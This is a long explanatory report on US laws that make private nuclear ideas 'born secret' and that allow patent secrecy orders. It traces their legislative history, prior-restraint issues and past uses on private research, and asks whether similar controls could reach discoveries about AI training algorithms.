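# Born-secret nuclear information and patent secrecy orders: government control of private ideas, and whether it could reach AI algorithms

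## What does it mean for an idea to be secret from birth?

Two United States laws let the federal government forbid people to disclose ideas they developed themselves, without government money or access to government secrets. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, covers information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers inventions described in patent applications. Nuclear information is nicknamed "born secret" or "born classified" because under the Atomic Energy Act its subject alone makes it secret from the moment of creation, without any official having to classify it.

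In a standard example, a private citizen who has never worked for the government or seen a classified document thinks of a design for a nuclear weapon and sketches it on a napkin. Steven Aftergood used this example in Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), an item in the newsletter he wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, and said that the government could, hypothetically, claim a lawful right to seize the napkin. He was writing on the day that the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the American nuclear weapons programme, announced that it was classifying parts of a privately developed laser process for enriching uranium. The DOE had not used the Act in this way for more than twenty years, and Secrecy News (2021) still gave 2001 as the most recent instance.

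### Ordinary classification

The napkin is an odd case because presidents, not Congress, wrote most American secrecy rules. They did so through executive orders, which are directives to the executive branch. Lauren Harper noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026) that these orders govern classification almost exclusively, and that nuclear weapons information is the most notable exception. Barack Obama signed the relevant order, Executive Order 13526, in 2009, and the White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces it.

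The order sets four conditions for making a piece of information secret, and all four must hold:

- An official with the authority to classify must make the decision.
- The government must own the information, have produced it or had it produced, or have it under its control.
- The information must belong to one of eight subject categories, which include weapons systems, cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security.
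- The official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

The official may not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security.

Under this system, a secret always begins with an official's decision. The document shows the official's name or position, the reason for the decision, and a date or event on which the secrecy will end. The order's term for this step is "original classification". When a later writer copies or paraphrases the secret into a new document and copies the markings too, that is "derivative classification". Harper cites 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures.

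For a private person, the condition about government ownership or control matters most. The order includes it in the definition of "information", which covers only knowledge that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. If a mathematician invents a new cipher at home, the order gives officials no power to classify it, because it belongs to the mathematician. This is true even though cryptology is on the list of subjects, and even if a qualified official is certain, and correct, that publication would do grave damage.

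The answer changes if the mathematician did the work under a defence contract, because the work was then produced for the government. Under the order, contractors, licensees and grantees who produce something they think needs classifying must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. So if two people have the same dangerous idea and only one is working under such a contract, the order covers only that person.

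The order's sanctions likewise apply to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, and range from a reprimand to dismissal and loss of access to secrets. Criminal charges for leaking depend on separate statutes, such as the Espionage Act of 1917.

### Two exceptions

The Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act can stop one American from sharing private information with another. Aftergood named them as the only instances in which the government asserts national security controls over private information. That is slightly too strong, because export controls also reach technical data that private companies produce, though only by requiring a licence to send listed goods or technical information abroad or to share them with foreign nationals.

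The Atomic Energy Act makes ideas secret from birth through a category called Restricted Data. Energy Department rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), define it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb or a reactor), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified the data. The definition applies regardless of who had the idea or who paid for it. The historian of science Peter Galison (2010), in *Secrecy in Three Acts*, compared this to eminent domain, the power by which a government takes private land for a road and pays the owner. But the government condemns land that is already someone's property, while its claim on a nuclear invention can begin as soon as the invention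 exists. Galison noted that a scientist in a private laboratory, with no government funds and no access to secrets, could therefore go to prison for publishing with "reason to believe" that publication would injure the United States.

The Invention Secrecy Act applies at a different point, when an inventor files a patent application. Normally, the inventor tells the public how the invention works and receives a temporary monopoly in return. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, lets the government stop this exchange before the invention is made public. If a defence agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the applicant to disclose the invention. An order on a private invention in which the government has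 no property interest is called a "John Doe order". The invention can be of any kind, nuclear or not, but it becomes secret only when the Commissioner issues an order, rather than at birth. The government cannot issue an order if the inventor never applies for a patent.

The table below compares the three systems. The criminal penalties come from the U.S. Code sections *Communication of Restricted Data* and *Penalty*, and the rule on how nuclear secrecy ends comes from the section *Control of Information*.

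| | Executive Order 13526 | Atomic Energy Act | Invention Secrecy Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers secrecy | An official's decision about government information | The subject of the information | A secrecy order on a patent application |
| Who decides | The president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority | Congress, through the definition; for private work, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy confirms in writing | A defence agency; the Commissioner of Patents then issues the order |
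| Whom it binds | Government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees | Anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully" | The applicant, and anyone else who knows of the order |
| How it ends | On a date or event fixed at the start, usually within 10 years and at most 25, with exceptions for human sources and key weapon design concepts | Only when officials declassify the data | After one year, unless the agency renews the order, which it may do repeatedly; later in war or national emergency |
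| Penalty | Reprimand, suspension, dismissal or loss of access; criminal charges need another statute | Up to life in prison for disclosure with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation; up to ten years for disclosure with reason to believe the data will be used that way | Up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine; possible loss of the patent and of any claim to compensation |

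The rules that apply depend on what the citizen drew on the napkin. A nuclear bomb design is Restricted Data as soon as it is drawn, and the same law applies to a friend who receives the napkin. A design for a better radar antenna is free of these controls until the inventor applies for a patent, when a defence agency may ask for a secrecy order. None of the three systems covers a private theory about the origins of the First World War.

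The length of the secrecy differs too. An ordinary secret normally has an expiry date, and a patent secrecy order lapses unless an agency renews it. Restricted Data stays secret unless officials release it. The statute directs them to review the data continuously and release whatever they can publish without undue risk, but it sets no deadline for any particular item.

### Prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, yet both statutes can restrict what private citizens say about their own ideas, even if they never agreed to secrecy. Ordinary classification mostly avoids this constitutional problem because government employees who handle secrets have agreed to keep them.

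In law, a prior restraint is a government or court order that forbids speech before it happens, rather than punishing it afterwards. The Free Speech Center, which publishes a reference work on the First Amendment, describes it as a form of censorship in which the government reviews material and prevents its publication. FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* gives the further examples of an injunction against speaking on a subject and a requirement to get official approval before publishing.

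Distrust of prior restraint is older than the United States. England once had licensing laws that restricted what printers could publish. William Blackstone, whose commentaries on English law were among the most widely read books in America at the founding, rejected prior restraint, and many of the founders agreed with him. Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota* describes this history and the Supreme Court's 1931 decision of that name, in which Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes relied on that history to strike down a court order that had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper.

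There is also a practical argument against stopping speech in advance: the public doesn't hear it, and the judge has to predict the harm. If the state instead punishes the speaker afterwards, the public has already heard the speech, and the court can look at what was said and what came of it. In a passage quoted in Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, the Supreme Court said the "special vice" of prior restraint is that it suppresses a communication before any adequate finding that the Constitution leaves it unprotected. In a 1976 case about press coverage of a murder trial, the Court called prior restraint the "least tolerable" infringement of First Amendment rights.

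Still, the presumption against prior restraint is not absolute. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused, but at least five of the nine justices, and perhaps six, accepted that a prior restraint could be constitutional in some circumstances. Justia notes that no cohesive doctrine has emerged about which ones. Nuclear secrets are an obvious candidate. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb with a preliminary injunction, a court order that forbids an act while a lawsuit is being decided.

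A patent secrecy order closely fits the definition of prior restraint, since an agency forbids disclosure in advance and doesn't need a judge's approval. The Atomic Energy Act is harder to classify because its criminal penalties come after disclosure, but its prohibition applies before anyone in the government knows the idea exists.

### Discoveries about AI algorithms

Officials and courts developed these powers with bombs, reactors and military inventions in mind. An AI algorithm discovery, by contrast, is a new method for building or training AI, such as one that produces an equally capable system with far less computation.

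To train an AI model, a developer runs a very large amount of data through it and adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at a time until its outputs improve. This often takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Suppose that a training run needs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and a researcher then finds a way of adjusting the numbers that gives an equally capable model for a hundredth of the computation. The same run would then need only 100 chips for 100 days. A university department could afford a project that was previously affordable only to a handful of companies.

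The discovery here is the method, which is separate from the chips and from the finished model, a computer file that can be very large. The method might consist of an equation and a page of code. A researcher who understands it can explain it to a colleague over lunch or take it to a new employer without copying any documents.

Nuclear materials are much harder to move or make than ideas. Galison describes how the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced about one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium a day by pushing a uranium gas through some 5,000 successive porous barriers. A spy who memorised the whole process would still have had to build the plant. The uranium itself is a physical object that guards can watch and inspectors can weigh.

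This contrast has limits, because someone who learns the AI method still needs chips, data and engineering skill, and some methods depend on too much fine detail to be reproduced from a short explanation. But a discovery that saves computation reduces the amount of equipment its possessor has to obtain, which a description of the Oak Ridge plant could not do for the spy. The closer nuclear parallel is the laser process that the Energy Department classified in 2001, which was attractive because it promised to make enrichment cheaper.

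If a private company makes such a discovery with its own money, Executive Order 13526 does not cover it, for the same reason that it does not cover the mathematician's cipher. That leaves the two statutes, or a new law like them. The next sections explain how the Atomic Energy Act came to cover private work, how often officials have used it against private researchers, what happened when a magazine fought back, and what an inventor can do about a patent secrecy order. They also cover officials' attempt in the 1970s to control research on cryptography, which like AI consists largely of mathematics and code, because the outcome bears on what officials could do now. Later sections consider whether the courts would uphold any of these powers, whether secrecy kept the ideas from spreading, and what its drawbacks were. The report then uses these findings to assess whether existing law could reach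 a discovery about AI algorithms, and what a born-secret law for AI would have to contain.

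## How does the Atomic Energy Act make private work secret?

Senator Brien McMahon introduced the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act on 20 December 1945, four months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The first version favoured openness. Its stated purposes included independent private research and the free spread of basic scientific information, and its section on information was titled "Dissemination of Information". Many nuclear scientists feared that the War Department would keep its wartime controls in peacetime, and the physicist Enrico Fermi warned that the country would lose its scientific lead unless research was free.

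McMahon's bill let anyone share basic scientific information, which included theory in physics, chemistry and biology as well as "all results capable of accomplishment". A new Atomic Energy Commission could use the Espionage Act of 1917 to restrict related technical information, which meant the processes for accomplishing those results. A physicist could therefore have announced that a reaction was possible, while an engineer might have had to keep the equipment that produced it secret. The bill was much stricter about materials, banning private ownership of anything that could fuel a bomb.

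Legislators dropped the distinction between basic science and technical information by the end of the winter. Arvin Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work on the American secrecy system, that they found it difficult to say where one ended and the other began, and came to see atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science as largely inseparable. In January and February 1946, news also broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. A Senate committee that already cared more about guarding "the secret" than the scientists did then became even more cautious.

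Secretary of War Robert Patterson also told the committee that the Espionage Act did not clearly stop people, even former government employees, from passing on military information in conversation or private letters, unless prosecutors could show subversive intent. He added that the Act did not prohibit anyone from communicating militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered or developed. The senators had therefore heard about private discoveries before they settled the final wording, although it never mentions them.

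In April 1946 the committee renamed the section "Control of Information" and created the category of Restricted Data. It covered "all data" on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to produce power. The only exception was data that the Commission decided it could publish without harming the common defence and security. This made the information secret by default, whereas the December bill had left technical information free until the Commission restricted it.

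The new rule continued wartime practice. Quist notes that all atomic energy information in the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, was already "born classified". Many members of the House of Representatives still thought the bill was too weak. They charged that it was a plot to give the bomb to the Soviet Union, and proposed returning the project to military control for five years. A motion to send the bill back to committee failed by only nine votes, and the Act became law on 1 August 1946. Quist quotes two early commentators who compared its secrecy rules to those of a tribe that walls up the image of its war god for fear that someone will steal or copy it.

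### The statute today

Congress rewrote the Act in 1954, mainly to let private companies develop nuclear power, but left the information controls largely intact. The present definition of Restricted Data, in Section 11(y), adds the "design" of weapons to their manufacture and use, and replaces "fissionable material" with "special nuclear material". It still begins with "all data", and sets no minimum for how important or original the data must be.

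The definition doesn't mention who produced the data. Quist and the DOE both read it as including private work, although government lawyers long disagreed about whether Congress had meant that.

Section 141 of the Act directs officials to control Restricted Data so as to protect the common defence and security. As far as security allows, they must also encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, because progress depends on a free exchange of ideas and criticism. The U.S. Code still assigns these duties to "the Commission", which ceased to exist in 1975. The DOE now controls Restricted Data.

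The Act enforces secrecy by defining several crimes, which differ mainly in what the accused must have intended or known. The table gives the current terms from the U.S. Code, including its separate section on disclosure by insiders.

| Section of the Act | Forbidden conduct | Who can commit it | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224(a) | Disclosing Restricted Data, or attempting or conspiring to | Anyone who has the data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
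| 224(b) | Disclosing Restricted Data | Anyone who has the data | Reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| 225 | Acquiring Restricted Data, or attempting or conspiring to | Anyone | The same intent as in 224(a) | Life in prison and a $100,000 fine |
| 226 | Removing, altering or destroying documents or equipment that contain Restricted Data and serve certain nuclear work, such as federally funded research | Anyone | The same intent as in 224(a) | Life in prison and a $20,000 fine |
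| 227 | Disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | Present and former government employees, service members, contractors and licensees; also anyone who conspires to disclose or receive the data | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient is unauthorised | A $12,500 fine |

Section 224(b) matters most to someone who just wants to publish, because a prosecutor does not have to show that the author wished to harm anyone. The statute refers to an advantage to "any foreign nation", including allies, so a disclosure that helped only the British weapons programme could qualify.

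Congress has changed the penalties several times. Until 1969 an intentional disclosure could carry the death penalty. In 1999 Congress raised the maximum fines to $100,000 under section 224(a) and $500,000 under section 224(b), even though 224(b) covers the less serious crime. A year later it cut the 224(b) fine to $50,000 and backdated the change, so the $500,000 figure was probably a drafting mistake.

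According to OpenJurist's *42 USC 2271*, the FBI investigates suspected crimes under the Act, and nobody may bring a case until the Attorney General has advised the Commission about it. Until Congress removed the requirement in 1990, the Attorney General also had to personally order each prosecution for the more serious offences. Prosecutors have ten years from the offence to bring charges under sections 224 to 226.

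Prosecuting someone for disclosing information can't make it secret again, so section 232 lets the government go to court before the disclosure. If the DOE judges that a person is about to violate the Act, or a regulation or order under it, the Attorney General may ask a court to forbid the violation. The judge may grant a temporary or permanent injunction once the government shows that a violation has happened or is about to. Someone who disobeys the injunction can be jailed for contempt of court, even though no jury has decided whether the disclosure was a crime. The government used this power in 1979 when it went to court over the hydrogen bomb article.

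### A physicist with an idea at home

Suppose a physicist working at home figures out how to make a nuclear weapon smaller, using only textbooks and published papers. She has never held a security clearance, worked for the government or taken a federal grant. On the DOE's reading of the Act, her notes are still Restricted Data as soon as she writes them, because they concern the design of atomic weapons. This is so even though the notes carry no classification stamp and nobody in the government knows they exist.

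An original design could be classified even if it drew only on public sources, under either of two rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. The first allows trained classifiers to treat a document as Restricted Data when it combines unclassified facts in a way that produces a classified statement. The second allows them to classify a large collection of unclassified facts if its selection, arrangement or completeness makes it valuable enough.

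She commits none of the crimes in the table by having the idea or keeping the notes in a drawer. Section 224 applies only if she discloses something. Section 225, which covers acquiring Restricted Data, applies only if she intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

If she then explains the idea to a trusted colleague, her liability under section 224 depends on what she has reason to believe about its use. A private conversation with an American who has no interest in helping a foreign government would be hard to prosecute under that section. In this one situation, the Act is stricter with a retired weapons designer than with an outsider like her. The designer could owe a fine under section 227 for the same conversation even if no harm was likely, because that section requires only that the designer knew, or had reason to believe, that the data was restricted and the colleague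 unauthorised.

Posting the design online is far riskier. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who publishes a useful weapon design has reason to believe a foreign government will use it. The physicist could answer that the design doesn't work or that foreign experts already know it. If officials learn of her plans before she publishes, they can seek an injunction to stop her.

The DOE's regulations impose more duties on a private researcher than the criminal provisions do. They apply to anyone who generates information that could be Restricted Data. If she plans to publish a document containing such information, she must have the DOE review it first. Until then, she must mark the document as a working paper and protect it at the highest level of secrecy that might apply. She would struggle to tell whether these rules apply to her, because the detailed guides that list which facts are secret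 are either classified or limited to people with a need to know.

An outsider who skips the review faces little punishment under the regulations, because most violations carry only administrative sanctions, such as a reprimand, suspension or dismissal, and she has no government job. But section 232 covers violations of regulations as well as of the Act, so the government could cite the missing review when it asks a judge to stop her.

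Under the regulations, an unauthorised release, such as publishing her article, would not automatically declassify anything, although the DOE will consider declassification if the disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible. People with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm whether her article is accurate or contains secrets, so she might never learn from an official whether her design was right.

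### Who decides about private information

The director of the DOE's Office of Classification usually decides whether new nuclear information is Restricted Data. But under section 1045.90 of the regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information, and neither can delegate the decision, which must be in writing. The DOE must then publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice need not reveal any details, and must protect both national security and the private party's interests. The section sets no deadline for the decision.

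This is hard to reconcile with the idea that data is secret from birth. If the physicist's notes became Restricted Data at her kitchen table, the Secretary has nothing left to classify. Quist states the stricter view that the government can declassify Restricted Data but has no power to determine that information is Restricted Data.

Under federal regulations, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed to be classified until the director of the Office of Classification decides its status. This rule is part of the definition of "initial determination" in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. Under national security classification, by contrast, new information is unclassified while it awaits a decision. In the 1960s, a committee of New York City lawyers described Restricted Data as "born secret" and information in all other areas of defence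 as "born free".

The director must also consider harm, which the Act's definition does not mention. Under the regulations, new information becomes classified only if its unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director considers:

- whether knowledgeable people already know the information or could easily work it out
- whether it would expose American weapons to countermeasures
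- whether it would help another country or terrorists to build a weapon
- whether its release would damage foreign relations
- whether its release would benefit public discussion, economic growth or the running of government programmes

The director must not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. Other rules forbid using classification to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. A company could invoke the rule on competition if it suspected that officials were protecting a rival.

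This harm test resembles the Act's own test for declassification, which also depends on "undue risk". In theory, every new fact about weapon design enters the category as soon as it exists, and officials then remove the harmless ones. In practice, the director combines these steps in a single decision, and never has to classify a harmless fact and then declassify it.

These rules do not fully settle the status of private work. The presumption of secrecy ends when the director decides, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can decide whether to classify private information. Section 1045.90 contains no criteria of its own for that decision. Its wording that the DOE "may classify" private information suggests that the information is not classified beforehand.

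The rule could mean either that the physicist's notes have been restricted from the start and the Secretary merely confirms this, or that they are unrestricted until the Secretary signs. The Act supports the first reading, because its definition covers "all data" with no exception for private work, and an agency can't narrow a statute by regulation. The wording of section 1045.90 supports the second.

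The difference matters if the physicist publishes before the Secretary has acted. On the first reading, she has disclosed Restricted Data, and the remaining question is what she had reason to believe about its use. On the second, there was no Restricted Data to disclose. Even a court that took the first reading might doubt she had the required state of mind, because the government's rules could have led her to think the information was unclassified. She largely loses that defence once she has received the Secretary's written decision.

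The DOE first issued these regulations, known as Part 1045, in 1997 and revised them in December 2018. In July 2026 the online Code of Federal Regulations carried a notice that Part 1045 had changed within the previous two weeks. The notice probably refers to an expiry date that never took effect. *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a DOE rule published in May, added expiry dates to many of the department's regulations to carry out an order from President Donald Trump. Most would have lapsed after one year unless the DOE extended them. Part 1045 would have had until 13 July 2031, because the Secretary of Energy had decided that regulations protecting classified information, personnel and facilities needed longer.

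The DOE withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026, after critics objected that regulations could expire without a proper review, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). Part 1045 has no expiry section in the Code of Federal Regulations for 13 July. The requirement that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decide in writing on private information was still in the eCFR in August, and the text of section 1045.90 dates from 2018.

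An identical proposal was still pending when the DOE withdrew the rule. If Part 1045 expired, private researchers could have less protection than they do now. The Act's definition, crimes and injunction power would remain, since only Congress can repeal them. But researchers would lose the rule that reserves decisions about private work for the top two officials, the duty to announce those decisions, and the ban on classifying in cases of significant doubt.

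### How subjects leave the category

The 1946 definition was so broad that when the Atomic Energy Commission began work in January 1947, hundreds of thousands of wartime documents were secret until someone reviewed them. The Commission took more than a year to release a substantial number. Scientists in its laboratories pressed for an end to all restrictions on basic science. The Commission first opened a few topics, including radiation instruments, particle accelerators and medical research.

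In August 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission went much further and lifted its restrictions on mathematics, all instruments, and research in the physical and biological sciences. The three exceptions were the fission process, weapons, and the properties of elements above atomic number 90. Uranium is number 92 and plutonium 94, so unclassified work on bomb fuel or reactors remained impossible. But mathematicians no longer had to ask whether a technique useful in nuclear research was secret.

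By 1953, private companies wanted to build power reactors and needed information that the Commission still held as Restricted Data. The 1954 Act gave them access to particular categories of this information, without making it public, if they accepted the Commission's security rules. The DOE now presumes that information about civilian power reactors is unclassified, except for methods of enriching uranium. It still presumes that the special features of naval reactors are Restricted Data.

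Under Section 142 of the Act, the DOE can declassify most Restricted Data on its own, but it needs the Defense Department's agreement for data that relates mainly to the military use of nuclear weapons. If the two departments disagree, the president decides.

They can also move such military data into a category misleadingly named "Formerly Restricted Data". This information is still classified, but it has left the special nuclear category so that the armed forces can protect it much as they protect other defence secrets. The two departments can return weapon design information to the special category. A similar arrangement lets the DOE and the Director of National Intelligence move information about foreign nuclear programmes out of that category, so that intelligence agencies can handle it more easily.

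Declassifying a subject doesn't guarantee that later discoveries in it will be unclassified. The DOE currently presumes that basic science in mathematics, chemistry, physics, engineering, materials science, biology and medicine is unclassified, but its regulations let officials depart from that presumption in particular cases. They also allow the director of the Office of Classification to classify new information in a previously declassified area, unless it has already spread widely in the open literature. The information must still fall within the Act's definition of Restricted Data, which would exclude a new theorem about prime numbers but could include a new mathematical method that was mainly useful for designing warheads.

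## When has the government used the Act on private research?

In July 1947, less than a year after the Atomic Energy Act became law, Attorney General Tom Clark wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission about "the problem of censorship of 'off-project' development", or nuclear work outside the government's own programme. He saw "considerable indication" that Congress had intended to stop anyone from spreading information about atomic energy, whether or not the government had sponsored the work. But he admitted that applying the Act to private activities was "not lacking in difficulties". He suggested Congress remove the doubt by adding a phrase such as "whatever the source of origin". The Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, sent the letter to the congressional committee on atomic energy the next day, but Congress did not amend the Act.

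For the next thirteen years the Commission seldom needed to rely on Clark's reading. Companies that wanted Restricted Data had to sign contracts or access permits that bound them to the Commission's security rules, so it already controlled whatever they discovered. Most of these companies wanted to build power reactors. A leaked reactor design might have lost the United States export orders and some Cold War prestige without seriously endangering the country.

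The Commission could also ask publishers to withhold information. In March 1950, according to Quist, it asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates for them, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed.

### Private work on the gas centrifuge

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that reactors and uranium bombs need. A gas centrifuge raises that share by spinning uranium gas very fast, which separates the two main forms because one is slightly heavier. In 1960 several American companies approached the Commission about centrifuge research. Its staff feared that the process would produce bomb material cheaply, in plants small enough to hide. But the Commission could not simply turn the companies away, because private firms in Western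 Europe had done much of the recent research and the government wanted American firms to win the international market in nuclear technology.

The staff first proposed giving companies the Commission's secret centrifuge data if they followed the security rules, gave the Commission all their technical data, and licensed their inventions to the government for a royalty. A company that didn't want the Commission's data would escape these conditions, so in November 1960 the staff proposed applying the rules to every centrifuge company.

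When the Commission published the proposal, companies questioned both the need for secrecy and the Commission's claim to their technical data. The Commission responded by making the rule more explicit. From 20 April 1961, the conditions applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired". Until then, companies had accepted secrecy in exchange for government information. The Commission now implied that a company's own centrifuge research would inevitably produce Restricted Data. Neither the Commissioners nor their staff openly acknowledged that they were treating private ideas as born secret.

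By 1964 the Commission's contractors were so far ahead of the private firms that Commission staff wanted to cut off the firms' access to government centrifuge data. Quist reports that in the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies with access permits to stop their centrifuge research, and all four did.

### Part 26

In the autumn of 1963 the Commission's classification staff began to doubt that the 1961 rule was enough. A few companies had contracts abroad to develop nuclear devices that the rule did not seem to cover. Others were developing equipment that was meant for non-nuclear purposes but would also help someone make bomb material. The staff considered declassifying the commercial uses, but feared this would help other countries build weapons. Many of the engineers involved had also worked on secret Commission projects, and the staff worried that more would take their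 ideas into private industry.

They decided instead to draft a new regulation, Part 26. Anyone who had developed Restricted Data privately would need a permit to share it, and the Commission would grant the permit if sharing would not endanger the common defence and security. In the July 1964 draft, the staff explicitly claimed for the first time that Restricted Data included information from someone who "may never have been engaged in any Government atomic energy activity".

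The staff also considered a complete ban on private people sharing or receiving Restricted Data about centrifuges. They rejected it because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was depriving people of property without due process and compensation. Franklin Parks, the Commission's legal expert on the access rules, concluded in March 1965 that the government would not have to pay. He thought any limits on speech were a reasonable use of the government's power to protect national security.

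Before publishing Part 26, the Commission showed it privately to the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented the major electric utilities and nuclear equipment makers. The Forum raised practical objections but not the constitutional ones. Its officials feared companies would have to reveal commercial secrets to get a permit, and said the Commission had not always kept such secrets from competitors. The staff added protections for commercial information and renamed the category "Private Restricted Data", and the Forum's representatives were pleased.

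### The legal argument of 1965

The Commission approved the revised draft in March 1965, on condition that its staff consult the Justice Department about its legal authority. In June, Wayne Barrett, a lawyer in the department's Office of Legal Counsel, told Parks that control over private discoveries would have been a drastic step for Congress. He would have expected it to appear in the opening sections of the Act, where Congress explained the reasons for its other domestic controls. He accepted that the definition of Restricted Data and the main criminal provisions, read on their own, could cover private work. But without direct evidence, he doubted that Congress had intended such sweeping authority.

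In September Barrett sent Parks a draft letter that examined each section on which the Commission relied. Parks set out his answers in November.

| Section of the Act | Barrett's objection | Parks's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 141: the Commission's policy is to control Restricted Data | This is a statement of policy and grants no power | Read it with the rest of the Act's chapter on information, which Congress wrote to protect "the secret of the bomb" |
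| 145(a): contractors and licensees must promise in writing to deny access to people without security clearance | Without a contract or licence, the Commission has no power to control disclosure | The written promise is just one way to carry out the policy in section 141 |
| 145(b): the Commission shall not "permit any individual to have access" without clearance | The Commission must not disclose the data itself; where Congress wanted to restrict other people, as in five other sections, it used different words | Security clearance is another way to carry out the same policy |
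| 161(i): the Commission may make rules to protect data that people receive in activities authorised under the Act | The power reaches only people with a contractual relationship to the government | The Commission would use section 161(p) instead, a general power to make rules that carry out the Act |
| 224 to 227: crimes | Congress designed these sections to deal with treasonable conduct and conspiracy | Parks did not dispute this |

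Parks conceded that Barrett's arguments had "substantial merit". His reply relied less on the wording of any section than on how anxious the public and Congress were to protect the bomb in 1945 and 1946. His use of section 161(p) also weakened the regulation, because someone who broke a rule under section 161(i) could face severe criminal penalties, but the Act attached none to section 161(p).

In early 1966 Parks expanded his case in a memorandum that quoted at length from the 1946 and 1954 congressional hearings. After a series of meetings, Justice Department officials accepted the regulation on the condition that the Commission remove the references to criminal penalties. The March 1967 version referred instead to the government's power to seek an injunction.

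### Why Part 26 failed

The Commission published the regulation for comment in spring 1967. The fullest response came from the New York City Bar Association's atomic energy committee, which described Restricted Data as "born secret". The committee argued that Congress had never considered private data, because companies began important private research only after the 1954 Act. The Commission was therefore inferring its power from the lack of an express limit to government data in the definition, which the committee called "fragile support" for so large a restriction on private people.

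The committee was wrong to claim that the hearings never touched on private work, because Secretary of War Patterson raised private discoveries with the senators in 1946. His testimony is some evidence for Parks's view, since the senators tightened the bill after hearing it. But Patterson was describing a gap in the Espionage Act, and the senators never said they intended to close it.

The committee also thought the regulation unconstitutional. It said the First Amendment allowed such limits on speech only when there was a clear and present danger of serious public harm, and only by the narrowest means. It also argued that criminal punishment would violate the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process of law. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the Commission was claiming a power of prior restraint.

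The Commission's lawyers tried to answer complaints about vagueness by defining more precisely which information the regulation covered. Other staff members then objected that the new definitions left too many loopholes. A broad definition gave researchers little warning of what they could not publish, but a precise list would miss discoveries that nobody had foreseen, which might be the most dangerous ones.

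Some of the staff suggested avoiding the problem with "no-fund" contracts, under which the government would pay nothing and the researcher would agree to keep the data secret. The Commission had used such contracts before it created access permits. Because the researcher would have consented, the contracts would answer the charge that the Commission lacked authority under the Act. The General Counsel's office opposed the idea. It considered a rule requiring private people to sign contracts "very unorthodox", because governments normally act by regulation and order. It also warned that separate negotiations could produce unequal treatment, which would raise constitutional problems of its own.

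The Commission published a revised Part 26 in December 1967 and maintained that it could lawfully control specific kinds of private information. The Atomic Industrial Forum, which had been friendly until then, replied that the Act did not expressly authorize such regulations and recommended asking Congress for clearer legislation. Harold Green, a law professor and former Commission lawyer, accepted that the Act gave the Commission the authority but questioned whether the regulation was constitutional or practical.

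The Commissioners reviewed another draft in January 1969. They were still unconvinced and referred the legal questions to outside authorities, and Part 26 never took effect.

### KMS and laser fusion

Later in 1969 the Commission faced the kind of case that Part 26 would have covered. Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, San Diego, believed that lasers could produce energy by fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei. He planned to shine lasers onto a small sphere of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The surface would evaporate, and the resulting pressure would crush the fuel until it fused. Earlier published work had focused on heating the fuel rather than compressing it. Brueckner took the idea to Keeve "Kip" Siegel, a former physics professor who ran a Michigan company called KMS Industries.

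When Brueckner told the government about his progress in October 1969, officials ordered him and Siegel to suspend the work immediately. The officials thought his method was too close to the design of the hydrogen bomb, which also compresses its fusion fuel. When the two men persisted, officials threatened Brueckner with jail, according to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which recounts a talk by the historian Alex Wellerstein.

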